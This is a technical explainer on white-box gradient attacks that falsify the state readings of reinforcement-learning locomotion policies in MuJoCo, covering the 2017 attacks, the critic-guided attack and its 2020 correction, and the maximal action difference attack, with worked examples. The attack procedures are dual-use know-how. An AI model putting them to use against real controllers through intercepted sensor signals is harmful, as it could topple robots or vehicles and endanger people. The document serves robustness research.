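# Gradient attacks on the state inputs of MuJoCo locomotion policies

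## Locomotion policies, their state vectors and the attack setting

A locomotion policy is a neural network that makes a simulated robot hop, walk or run. At every control step it receives a state vector, a list of numbers describing the robot's body (joint angles, velocities and, for some robots, contact forces), and outputs a command for each motor. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process in which the simulator returns a reward after each step and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. A gradient attack alters the state vector that the trained network receives but leaves the network itself unchanged. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate which small errors in the state vector will do the most harm. These errors can make the robot fall or stall, even when random noise of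 the same size would barely affect it.

The policies control simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies in contact with the ground. Most researchers use the MuJoCo tasks from the software library OpenAI Gym or its successor, Gymnasium. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized the attack setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, where they also introduced two of the main attacks and tested them on eight combinations of task and training algorithm.

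### The tasks and their state vectors

Hopper, the simplest of the walking robots, has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three hinges and confined to a vertical plane. Gymnasium's *Hopper* page lists the 11 numbers that the policy receives, of which five are positions (the height of the torso and the angles of the torso, thigh, leg and foot) and six are velocities (the torso's forward, vertical and angular velocity, and the angular velocity of each hinge). The list excludes the distance travelled. The numbers are in metres, radians, metres per second or radians per second, so a change of 0.05 means different things for different coordinates, and experimenters divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before they limit the size of the attack.

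| Task | Robot | Motor commands | Numbers in the state vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, in a vertical plane | 3 | 11 |
| Walker2d | two legs, in a vertical plane | 6 | 17 |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, in a vertical plane | 6 | 17 |
| Ant | four legs, in three dimensions | 8 | 111 |
| Humanoid | legs and arms, in three dimensions | 17 | 376 |
| InvertedPendulum | a pole balanced on a sliding cart | 1 | 4 |
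| Reacher | a two-joint arm that reaches for a target | 2 | 11 |

The sizes come from the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who did not test HalfCheetah. The figures for HalfCheetah come from LAMOUR's *MuJoCo HalfCheetah Environment Documentation*, part of a reinforcement-learning project. InvertedPendulum and Reacher are not walking tasks, but they are useful small cases.

Most entries in the Ant and Humanoid state vectors describe something other than posture. In older versions of Ant, according to Gymnasium, 84 contact-force entries follow the 27 positions and velocities. Humanoid's vector has 376 entries, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many simulations in parallel. The first 45 are 22 positions and 23 velocities, the same kinds of entry that make up Hopper's whole vector. The rest are 140 entries for the mass and inertia of the body parts, 84 for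 their velocities, 23 for actuator forces and 84 for external forces.

Some of the rest carry no information because they are always zero. According to Gymnasium's *Humanoid* page, the current version has 348 numbers, down from 376, because its maintainers removed entries that were always zero. The page also records reports that the contact forces in older versions of the task were always zero with certain releases of the Python interface to MuJoCo, and the Gym documentation gives the same warning for Ant. Ordinary gradient training never changes the weights on an input that is always zero, so they keep their random starting values, and an attacker who is allowed to write a nonzero number there can use them. How many of Ant's 111 coordinates carried information in a given experiment depends on the software installed.

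### What PPO, TRPO and DDPG leave to differentiate

The policy under attack, the victim policy, nearly always comes from one of three training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) train a policy that draws its action at random from a Gaussian distribution:

a ~ N(μ(s), Σ)

The network computes the mean μ(s) from the state vector s. In the PPO policies of Zhang and colleagues, the covariance Σ is diagonal and the same in every state, so a false reading can change only the mean of the action distribution. These networks are much smaller than typical image models. The mean network for Hopper, with 11 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 3 outputs, has 5,123 weights and biases, so a gradient through it takes very little computation.

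Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a deterministic policy, a = π(s). Zhang and colleagues used a policy network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units.

Alongside the policy, each algorithm trains a critic, a second network that estimates future return. Critics come in two kinds, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the standard definitions:

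V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the robot starts in s and follows the policy ]

Q(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the robot starts in s, takes action a, then follows the policy ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. On Hopper 100 steps last 0.8 seconds, so a critic's estimate mostly reflects the next second or two of motion. The returns that papers report, however, are undiscounted sums over the whole episode.

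DDPG needs Q, because it improves the policy by following the slope of Q with respect to the action. That is convenient for an attacker. If s is the true state and ŝ a false one, Q(s, π(ŝ)) rates the action that the false reading provokes by its consequences in the true state, and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to ŝ:

∇Q(s, π(ŝ)) = J(ŝ)ᵀ · ∇ₐQ(s,a), evaluated at a = π(ŝ)

J is the Jacobian of the policy, the matrix of rates at which each motor command changes with each coordinate of the state vector. The attack needs both factors in the formula, one for how steeply the policy reacts to a change in the state and one for how much that reaction hurts performance.

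PPO and TRPO train a state-value function V(s) but no action-value function Q(s, a). Because V takes no action as input, V(ŝ) estimates the return from actually being in the perturbed state ŝ, not the return from being in the true state s and acting as if it were ŝ. An attacker can still differentiate a PPO policy network, but must either work without an estimate of the damage or train a new critic.

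### False readings, true physics

Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a modified Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. The ordinary model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and the discount factor γ. They add one component, the perturbation set B(s), which contains every false state vector that the attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. The attacker is a function ν that picks one of them, ν(s) ∈ B(s), and each step then runs as follows:

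a ~ π(· | ν(s)),  s′ ~ p(· | s, a),  reward = R(s, a, s′)

The false state appears only in the first expression. Physics and reward both follow the true s. In nearly all the MuJoCo experiments B(s) is a box around the true state,

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i },

which mathematicians call an ℓ∞ ball. The number ε is the budget. It applies to the normalized state, so ε = 0.075 allows an error of 0.075 standard deviations in each coordinate.

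The box is centred on the true state at every step, so errors in the readings cannot accumulate, though their effects on the body can. The false state does not have to make physical sense. The attacker may report a torso that is slightly too high together with a vertical velocity that no motion could have produced, and may reverse both errors at the next step.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's aim as finding the function ν that minimises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Gradient attacks only approximate this optimal adversary, because they search for a harmful false state at each step separately and do not plan ahead. The paper also distinguishes untargeted attacks, which push the policy away from the action it would have taken, from targeted attacks, which push it towards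 an action or a second policy of the attacker's choosing.

Good performance on true state readings does not by itself protect a policy from attack. Zhang and colleagues show this with a toy task of three states and two actions, in which the attacker can present any state as any other. Without an attacker, the best policy earns a reward at every step, for a discounted total of 100. Under attack it earns nothing, because each false state makes it choose the wrong action. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 with or without the attacker, because its choices do not depend on the state. Performance and insensitivity to the input are also separate properties in the locomotion tasks, although the attack budgets there are far tighter.

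Attacks on state readings differ from other ways of disturbing a robot. Wu and colleagues list five targets in a reinforcement-learning system: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Making the robot's leg heavier or the floor more slippery changes the environment, but the policy still reads its state correctly. Tampering with the actions sends an unwanted torque to the motors regardless of what the network has computed. A false reading has to pass through the network first, so its effect on the torque for a given ε depends on how sharply the network's output changes with its input. Results for heavier limbs or added forces are therefore weak evidence of the losses that false readings cause.

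The standard assumption is a white-box attacker, who can read the policy's weights and, in some attacks, the critic's as well. The attacker also knows the true state exactly and can rewrite the whole vector at every step before it reaches the policy. The only limits are that the perturbation must stay within a budget and that the attacker cannot change the weights, which are frozen after training, or the laws of physics. Computation time is unlimited because the simulator waits for each action, whereas a physical Hopper would need a new command every 8 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues mention sensor error and interception of the signal between sensor and controller as real counterparts. Interception fits the assumptions better, because sensor error is not computed from the policy's weights. The attack return, which is the average return under perturbation, is therefore at most a pessimistic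 guide to performance under sensor error.

### The signed-gradient step and its repeated form

Suppose the attacker has chosen a function L(ŝ) to make as small as possible, for instance Q(s, π(ŝ)). The one-step attack treats L as a straight line near the true state. If g is the gradient of L there and δ the change to the state vector, then

L(s + δ) ≈ L(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the coordinates do not compete for a shared allowance. The sum is smallest when every coordinate moves by the full budget against its own slope:

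ŝ = s − ε · sign(g)

This is the signed-gradient step, known in the image-classifier literature as the fast gradient sign method. The predicted fall in L is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Every coordinate with a nonzero slope adds to this sum, so under the same ε, a state vector of 376 numbers can allow a larger predicted fall than a vector of 11.

A neural network is not a straight line, and over the full width of the box the slope may change sign. The repeated form takes K smaller steps, works out the gradient afresh at each, and brings any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge:

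ŝₖ₊₁ = clip( ŝₖ − η · sign(∇L(ŝₖ)), s − ε, s + ε ),  ŝ₀ = s

This is projected gradient descent, with clipping as the projection. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for ℓ∞ budgets with step size η = ε/K, which makes clipping unnecessary because K steps cannot leave the box. However, a coordinate then reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If three of ten steps go the opposite way, it ends at 0.4ε. With larger steps and clipping, the search can change direction and still reach a corner of the box, so two attacks with the same name, ε and K can differ in strength.

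### One control step of Hopper

The limits, reward and timing below come from Gymnasium's page for the current version of Hopper. The page for older versions lists the same 11 coordinates and 3 torques. The individual readings are invented for illustration.

Suppose the simulator outputs a torso height of 1.20 m, a lean of 0.050 rad and nine other numbers, and the budget of 0.075 that Zhang and colleagues used for Hopper corresponds to 0.010 m in height and 0.004 rad in lean. The attacker feeds the true vector through the policy, computes the gradient, takes the K steps and gives the policy a false vector whose first two entries are 1.21 m and 0.046 rad. The policy then sets the foot motor to −0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, instead of the 0.3 it would have chosen from the true vector. The thigh and leg motor settings change too.

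MuJoCo applies these torques to the real body, at 1.20 m and 0.050 rad, for four simulation steps of 0.002 seconds. If the torso moves forward 0.016 m, the reward is 1 for staying upright, plus 0.016/0.008 = 2 for speed, minus a penalty of at most 0.003 for effort. The simulator then checks the true state. If the height has dropped to 0.7 m or the lean has reached 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) in either direction, the episode ends and all later reward is lost. Otherwise the robot continues from a slightly worse posture, and the attacker gets a new box around the new state. This can repeat up to 1,000 times in an 8-second episode.

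A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode earns a return of about 1,000. If its return under attack is far below 1,000, the robot fell early or moved backwards. A return near 1,000 may mean only that the robot stalled.

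## The first attacks and the critic-guided attack, 2017 to 2020

The earliest gradient attacks on reinforcement-learning policies altered images, mostly frames from Atari games. In 2017 two research groups applied the idea to policies that take short state vectors as input. Both had to choose a loss, the function that the attacker maximizes or minimizes. This choice is easy for an image classifier, because any wrong label counts as a success, but a motor command has no correct label, and a small change to it may do no harm.

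### Larger motor commands as the aim

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, attacked policies that they had trained with TRPO on InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Their loss was the squared length of the mean action:

L(s) = ‖μ(s)‖² = μ₁² + μ₂² + …

The attacker tries to increase it, on the reasoning that larger commands can make the robot unstable. The perturbation is the gradient multiplied by a constant:

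δ = ε ∇L(s) = 2ε J(s)ᵀ μ(s)

Here J is the Jacobian of the mean network. Mandlekar and colleagues avoided the signed-gradient step because, they argued, the coordinates of a state vector stand for different physical quantities, so a step of the same size in each would be badly scaled. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe this attack as a weak version of the fast gradient sign method. The constant ε multiplies the gradient but doesn't limit the change in any coordinate, so it is not a budget in the sense used for the later attacks. At the same ε, a policy that reacts sharply to its input receives a larger perturbation than one that reacts mildly, and the perturbation is zero wherever the mean action is zero.

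The weakness of this loss is that a large command is not necessarily a bad one. A Hopper that is about to push off needs a strong torque, and a stronger one may carry it further. The paper's own measurements support this. Based on a result in linear control theory, the researchers expected robust policies to use smaller commands, and they compared ordinary policies with policies they had trained under adversarial changes to the physics. The mean squared command was lower for the adversarially trained policies on InvertedPendulum (0.015 against 1.41) and Walker (8.7 against 15.2), but slightly higher on HalfCheetah (5.9 against 5.6) and more than twice as high on Hopper (4.6 against 2.2). The researchers concluded that other factors also determine robustness.

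Mandlekar and colleagues distinguish dynamics noise, which changes quantities such as mass and friction, from process noise, which moves the robot's actual body, and observation noise, which changes only what the policy reads. Observation noise is the attack on the state vector. The paper provides little evidence about the effect of false readings, because most of its experiments used the other two kinds of noise and it omits the observation noise results for lack of space.

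In the process-noise test on InvertedPendulum, the gradient perturbation changed the actual state of the cart and pole at randomly chosen steps. The ordinary TRPO policy was highly susceptible. A policy trained on gradient perturbations did best at the frequencies used in its training, up to one step in ten, while a policy trained on random perturbations did better at higher frequencies. On Walker, under changing physics, training with either random or adversarial changes preserved the return, and the researchers said it was unclear whether the adversarial kind brought a substantial benefit. Because results varied so much between runs, they trained 15 policies of each type and reported the one with the best learning curve.

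### The action with the lowest value

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, criticized the reporting of best runs and the loss, which they called a heuristic. They proposed measuring harm with the critic. They defined the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q value, and an attack as any perturbation that makes the policy more likely to take that action.

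The definition is simplest for a policy that chooses from a short menu of actions. Pattanaik and colleagues used double deep Q-learning (DDQN), in which a network outputs one Q value per action and the policy takes the action with the highest. They turned the Q values into probabilities with a softmax function and had the attacker minimize

L(s) = −log π(a_w | s)

where a_w is the worst action. Sandy Huang and colleagues, in their attack on Atari policies earlier that year, had instead lowered the probability of the best action. The difference can matter. Suppose that three actions have Q values of 10, 9 and −50. An attacker who only drives the policy away from the first may end up with the second, at a cost of 1, when the third would have cost 60.

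DDPG's actions are continuous. There is usually a lowest-valued action, but a small false reading can rarely make the policy choose it. The attacker therefore looks for the permitted false reading ŝ that minimizes Q(s, π(ŝ)).

Pattanaik and colleagues gave two ways to search for it. The simpler one uses no gradient. The attacker adds small random noise to the true state, feeds the result to the policy, and asks the critic for the value of the resulting action in the true state. After a set number of draws the attacker shows the policy the candidate with the lowest value. The other version uses the gradient to choose the direction and random draws to choose the distance:

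1. Compute the policy's own action π(s) and its value Q(s, π(s)), which is the value to beat.
2. Compute the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the state, and divide it by its Euclidean length to get a direction u.
3. Draw a random number n between 0 and 1 and form the candidate ŝ = s − n·u.
4. Feed ŝ to the policy and compute Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of the resulting action in the true state.
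5. Keep ŝ if this value is the lowest so far, and return to step 3 until the draws run out.

The printed algorithm takes ε as an input but never uses it, so presumably ε scales the distance in step 3. The limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, after the researchers scale the state to run from 0 to 1. The attacker computes the gradient only once per control step, so all the candidates lie on one line through the true state.

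### What the 2017 experiments measured

The attack curves in the paper are for DDQN on two small tasks, cart-pole and mountain car. Cart-pole is a pole balanced on a cart, like InvertedPendulum, but the policy can only push left or right. In mountain car an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Pattanaik and colleagues plotted the reward against the size of the perturbation for four attacks:

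| Attack | Uses a gradient | Picks the candidate with the lowest Q at the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction with random distances | yes | yes |
| Random noise | no | yes |
| Repeated gradient descent | yes | no |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | yes | no |

The first attack did the most damage. Random noise with a final check against the critic came second, ahead of the two attacks at the bottom of the table. It beat gradient descent without the check, which suggests that the check contributed much of the attack's strength. On cart-pole, the new loss cannot explain the advantage over Huang's attack, because there are only two actions. Raising the probability of the worse action lowers the probability of the better one by the same amount, so the two losses push in the same direction.

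The researchers also attacked a Q-learner that used radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps spread over the state space, instead of a deep network. It lost less reward than the deep networks did. They suggested that deep networks interpolate less smoothly between states, so a small change in the reading can lead to a different action.

In a different experiment for locomotion, they trained DDPG policies on Hopper and HalfCheetah, then trained them further while the gradient attack altered their readings. The perturbation size was 0.03 for Hopper and 0.05 for HalfCheetah. They then tested the policies with true readings on robots with changed physical parameters, averaging each result over 100 episodes per parameter setting and four random seeds. Over a wide range of parameters, the adversarially trained policies earned higher returns than ordinary policies trained for the same total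 number of steps.

That evidence is about training and does not show how much return a walking robot loses when an attacker falsifies its readings. Neither 2017 paper reports that loss for a locomotion policy. Zhang and colleagues make the same observation about the DDPG experiments. They measured the losses themselves in 2020, after changing the formula for the gradient.

### The correction of 2020

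The change concerns step 2 of the algorithm. Pattanaik and colleagues differentiate Q(s, π(s)), in which the state appears twice, so their gradient has two terms:

∇Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + J(s)ᵀ ∇ₐQ

A false reading can change the value only through the action. Zhang and colleagues therefore hold the true state s₀ fixed and differentiate Q(s₀, π(s)) with respect to the reading s. This excludes the term ∂Q/∂s, which describes how the value would change if the robot itself were in a different state.

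A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let

Q(s, a) = −3s − (a − 2s)²,  π(s) = s,  s₀ = 1,

and let the attacker take one signed step of 0.1. In the true state the best action would be 2, but the policy chooses 1, for a value of −3 − (1 − 2)² = −4.

The original formula gives Q(s, π(s)) = −3s − s², whose slope at s = 1 is −5. The direct effect of the state contributes −7 and the effect through the action contributes +2. Because the slope is negative, an attacker who wants a lower value increases the reading to 1.1. The policy then chooses 1.1, which is closer to the best action.

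The corrected formula gives Q(1, π(s)) = −3 − (s − 2)², whose slope at s = 1 is +2. So the attacker lowers the reading to 0.9, and the policy chooses a worse action than before.

| | Slope at s₀ | Reading shown | Action taken | Value in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | −4.00 |
| Original gradient | −5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −3.81 |
| Corrected gradient | +2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −4.21 |

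The original algorithm would not have passed 1.1 to the policy. Its final selection compares values in the true state, where −3.81 is higher than −4, so it rejects the candidate. It also rejects every other candidate between 1 and 1.1, because they all lie on the wrong side of the true state. The gradient error therefore makes the attack ineffective at this step but does not help the robot.

Zhang and colleagues instead repeat the signed-gradient step on Q(s₀, π(s)) without this selection and give the policy the last point of the search, whatever its value. With the uncorrected gradient, this attack could therefore improve the robot's action. Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected form was more successful.

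DDPG's training makes the superfluous term a bigger problem. Training moves the policy's action towards the critic's maximum, where the slope with respect to the action is zero. For a well-trained policy, the useful term is therefore close to zero at the true state, unless the best command lies at a motor's limit, and the original gradient consists almost entirely of ∂Q/∂s. The corrected search also starts with a gradient close to zero. But a signed step has its full length no matter how small the gradient is, and the slope normally gets steeper as the action moves away from the maximum.

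### Why the attack fails with a state-value critic

PPO and TRPO train only a state-value function, V, which estimates how good it is to be in a state, not how good it is to act on a false report of that state. Zhang and colleagues still adapted the attack to PPO by searching for the false state ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). The attack was weak, which they attributed to this mismatch, because an action suited to ŝ may also be good in the true state.

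In the one-dimensional example this attack repeats the original error exactly. For a deterministic policy V(s) equals Q(s, π(s)), so the gradient of V is the uncorrected gradient, and the attacker again moves the reading to 1.1. This time there is no Q with which to reject it. V can rate an action only through the state that follows it, by the relation

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

and to use that the attacker would need a copy of the physics as well as the network weights.

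In Hopper, for example, V is presumably low when the torso leans close to the angle at which the episode ends. If the torso leans 0.050 rad, the attack may change the reading to 0.054. A competent policy then corrects a little harder, which may be harmless or even steady the robot. But any false reading changes the action somewhat, so the attack can still do damage by accident. It lowered the return of the vanilla Hopper policy that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it hardly affected their Walker2d policy and did not change the average return of their Humanoid policy.

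An experiment outside MuJoCo separates the two uses of V more clearly. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked PPO policies in a motorway-driving simulator. They computed perturbations either from the gradient of V or from the policy network to make its preferred action less likely. They then applied each perturbation either to the policy's readings or to the simulated traffic itself. The attack through the policy network did more damage when only the readings changed, but the attack through V did more when the real positions and speeds of the other cars changed. The gradient of V does lead to dangerous situations, but they harm the car only if it is actually in them. The driving policy chose among five actions, so the effect sizes do not carry over to continuous torques, though the explanation does not depend on the kind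 of action.

Schott and colleagues also trained policies against each attack. Training on readings altered through V brought no improvement in denser traffic. They attribute this to the policy seeing readings that look dangerous in safe situations and learning to treat danger signs as harmless. Zhang and colleagues got a worse result with PPO on Hopper. When they trained with the same kind of attack active in half of the steps, the return without any attack was 174, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. The confusion that Schott and colleagues describe may have contributed, but adversarial training is often unstable for other reasons too.

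### Dependence on the critic

For DDPG the attacker does have a Q network, but the corrected attack is only as good as that network. Zhang and colleagues name three possible failures: the network may be inaccurate after training, its output may jump when the action changes slightly, or its gradients may be uninformative. In each case the attacker gets no reliable direction. Pattanaik and colleagues had assumed that the Q values were close to optimal, but acknowledged that no general proof guarantees this for neural networks.

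Even a critic with accurate values can have misleading slopes, because training penalizes errors in the value and ignores errors in its slope. Suppose that in the example above the attacker's critic is slightly wrong, and estimates the value of action a in the true state as

Q̂(1, a) = −3 − (a − 2)² − 0.05 · sin(100(a − 1))

The error never exceeds 0.05, just over 1 per cent of the value of the policy's own action. But at a = 1, the ripple adds a slope of −5 to the correct slope of +2, giving a total of −3. Even with the corrected formula, the attacker therefore raises the reading to 1.1, which improves the robot's action. Using the same critic for a final selection only partly fixes this. The selection would reject 1.1 but accept a reading of 1.015, which the critic values at −4.02 when the true value is −3.97.

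The critic-guided attack makes it hard to judge how robust a policy is, because the return under attack depends on the critic, which takes no part in controlling the robot. Two identical policy networks with different critics can give different returns under attack, and a high return may mean only that the critic guided the attack poorly. The attack also cannot be run on a policy released without its critic.

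Even with an exact critic, the attacker does not plan ahead, because Q(s, a) is the value of an action assuming the attack stops afterward. One action might make the robot lose a stride but leave it balanced, while another slows it less but leaves it in a state where the next false reading will topple it. The first action has the lower Q-value, but an attacker who intends to continue should prefer the second. Identifying it would require a value function that accounts for later perturbations.

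Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks that do not depend on the training critic. The maximal action difference attack uses only the policy network. The robust Sarsa attack fits a new Q network to the frozen policy and penalizes the kind of ripple shown in the example.

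## The maximal action difference attack, 2020

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the false state vector that changes the policy's action distribution the most, without estimating how much the change will reduce the robot's return. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a theorem that is more useful to a defender. The theorem states that if a policy's actions barely change anywhere inside the perturbation set B(s), no attacker can reduce its return by much. The attack therefore looks for the largest change, although the theorem does not guarantee that this change does the most harm.

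### The bound on lost value

Let V(s) be the value of a policy without an attacker and Ṽ(s) its value when the best possible attacker falsifies its readings. The theorem limits the gap between them in terms of the total variation distance D_TV. For two probability distributions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities (half the integral, for continuous actions). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The bound is

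max [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · R_max

The left maximum is over all states s, and the right maximum is over all states s and all false states ŝ in B(s). R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step.

A policy with falsified readings behaves exactly like a different policy with true readings, namely π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)), so Zhang and colleagues could base the proof on an existing bound on the difference in value between two policies. The 1 in the brackets accounts for reward lost at the moment of the wrong action. The much larger second term accounts for the robot ending up in states that the original policy would seldom have visited. For the policy that chose at random in the three-state toy task, the distance is 0, so the attacker cannot reduce its reward.

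At γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max. The sum of discounted rewards must lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no attacker could cause a loss of more than 200 R_max. The bound therefore improves on this limit only when the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. For a Gaussian policy with one motor, this requires the false reading to shift the mean command by at most 2.5 per cent of the command's standard deviation.

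One of the NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked whether γ/(1−γ) would do in place of γ/(1−γ)². That would reduce α to 200 R_max and make the bound far more useful, but a simple example rules it out. Suppose a robot earns R_max per step while upright and −R_max per step from the moment it falls. It never falls without an attacker, and under attack it has a small probability p of choosing the fatal action at each step. The distance is then p. A fall at the first step costs 200 R_max, and the discounted chances of falling over all later steps add up to about 100p, so the expected loss is close to 20,000 p R_max. (This is 1 per cent more than the published constant allows. The proof appears to omit a factor of 1/(1−γ) from its first term, and restoring it gives α = 20,000 R_max.)

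The constant is large because some tasks are that fragile. The theorem does not show that Hopper is one of them, and a robot that can recover from a stumble may lose much less. The inequality also gives only an upper bound on the loss. If two actions have the same consequences, a false reading can switch the policy completely from one to the other, a distance of 1, without reducing the robot's reward. The theorem gives the attacker a reason to look for large action changes, since small ones can do only limited damage, but it does not rank the large ones by the harm they do.

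### From total variation to squared action changes

Total variation is awkward to optimize, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over actions drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects the two:

D_TV ≤ √( D_KL / 2 )

For two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ, the KL divergence has a short formula:

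D_KL = ½ · (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

The MAD attack looks for the ŝ in B(s) that makes this as large as possible. The factor of ½ doesn't affect the choice of ŝ. When Σ is diagonal, as in the PPO policies, the formula squares the change in each motor command, divides it by that motor's variance and adds up the results, so a change of 0.1 counts for more on a motor whose command normally varies little. Mandlekar and colleagues had rewarded large commands, whereas the MAD objective rewards distance from the original command, so cutting a strong push-off torque to zero counts as a success.

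The theorem doesn't apply usefully to DDPG directly because DDPG's policy is deterministic, and two different fixed actions have a total variation distance of 1 however close together they are. For the theory, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the DDPG action. The total variation distance is then roughly proportional to d/σ for small d, where d is the Euclidean distance between π(s) and π(ŝ). Their formula gives the coefficient as √(2/π), about 0.80, but the derivation omits the factor of 1/2 in the main theorem's definition of total variation. Including it gives 0.40. The coefficient doesn't affect the attack, which sets Σ to the identity matrix and maximizes ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖². Because of the added noise, the guarantee covers a noisy version of the policy. Reducing the noise brings that version closer to the real policy but increases the total variation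 distance and therefore the bound.

### The zero gradient at the true state

The signed-gradient step fails on this objective if the search starts at the true state. There μ(ŝ) equals μ(s), so the divergence is 0, the lowest value it can take, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its lowest point. The sign of zero is zero, and the search never moves. Near the true state the divergence is approximately quadratic in the change δ:

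D_KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J δ

J is again the Jacobian of the mean network. The gradient in the critic-guided attack combined J with the slope of the critic, whereas this expression combines J with Σ⁻¹. Because the expression is quadratic, doubling the budget roughly quadruples the divergence and roughly doubles the total variation distance.

Zhang and colleagues got the search moving with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a gradient method that adds Gaussian noise at each step. Statisticians use it to draw samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−g(z)), and *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) applies it to the training of policies. In the MAD attack it only has to find a good false state. At each control step, the attack works as follows:

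1. Compute the mean action μ(s) for the true state and store it.
2. Set ŝ = s.
3. Compute the gradient of D_KL at ŝ and add a vector of Gaussian noise, √(2/(βη)) · ξ, where ξ has a standard normal entry for each coordinate.
4. Move each coordinate of ŝ by η, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the noisy gradient.
5. Clip any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and return to step 3 until the K steps run out.
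6. Give the policy the last ŝ.

The gradient is zero at the first step, so the noise alone determines the direction. After that, the gradient is nonzero and the search can follow it. A random starting point inside the box would also avoid the zero gradient, but noise at every step can help the search escape a shallow local maximum later.

The search can still miss the largest change, so the divergence it finds is only a lower limit on the true maximum. A policy that resists the attack may have weak points that the search did not find. To get an upper limit, Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation, which replaces the curved functions inside the network with simpler bounds and so overestimates how far the action can move. This can guarantee that no false reading in the box shifts the action by more than a certain amount. A guarantee about return would also require bounds on the simulator's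 physics, and they left that problem open.

### A linear policy worked by hand

Take a policy with two state coordinates and two motors, whose mean action is μ(s) = Ws, with

W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 1]],  Σ = diag(0.25, 1),  ε = 0.075

The first motor's mean command is 2s₁ − s₂ and the second's is 0.5s₁ + s₂. A change δ in the reading shifts the mean by Wδ in every state, so the quadratic formula is exact:

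D_KL = ½ · (16.25 δ₁² − 15 δ₁δ₂ + 5 δ₂²)

This function is convex, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. There are four corners to check:

| Change to the reading | Change to the mean action | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, −ε) | (0.225, −0.0375) | 0.102 |
| (−ε, ε) | (−0.225, 0.0375) | 0.102 |
| (ε, ε) | (0.075, 0.1125) | 0.018 |
| (−ε, −ε) | (−0.075, −0.1125) | 0.018 |

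Errors of opposite sign add up in the first motor and partly cancel in the second. The first motor's squared change also counts four times as much, because its variance is a quarter of the second's. The two best corners therefore score almost six times as high as the other two, although all four use the whole budget. If Hopper's policy were linear, an attacker could check all 2,048 corners of its 11-dimensional box. Ant's box has 2¹¹¹ corners, which is too many to check, and for a real, nonlinear network the maximum may not lie at a corner.

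Suppose η = ε/10 = 0.0075 and K = 10. The gradient is (16.25δ₁ − 7.5δ₂, −7.5δ₁ + 5δ₂), which is zero at the start. Suppose also that noise makes the first step raise both coordinates, towards one of the poor corners. The gradient there is (0.066, −0.019), so without further noise the remaining nine steps raise the first coordinate and lower the second. The search ends at (ε, −0.8ε), with a divergence of 0.088. Because the first step went the wrong way in the second coordinate, the search ends two steps short of the corner (ε, −ε). With η = ε/5, clipping holds the first coordinate at its limit while the second continues to fall, and the search reaches the corner after seven steps.

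The example also shows that the bound is uninformative at this budget. A KL divergence of 0.102 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.18. Multiplying this distance by 19,802 gives an upper bound on the loss of about 3,500 R_max, but the largest possible loss is 200 R_max.

### How much noise the search uses

The parameter β sets the strength of the noise, but the paper's appendix describes it in two conflicting ways. In the description of the Langevin method, β is an inverse temperature, so a small value means strong noise. In the training settings for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, which use the same search to compute a training penalty, β is a "temperature parameter" set to 10⁻⁵, and a small temperature means weak noise.

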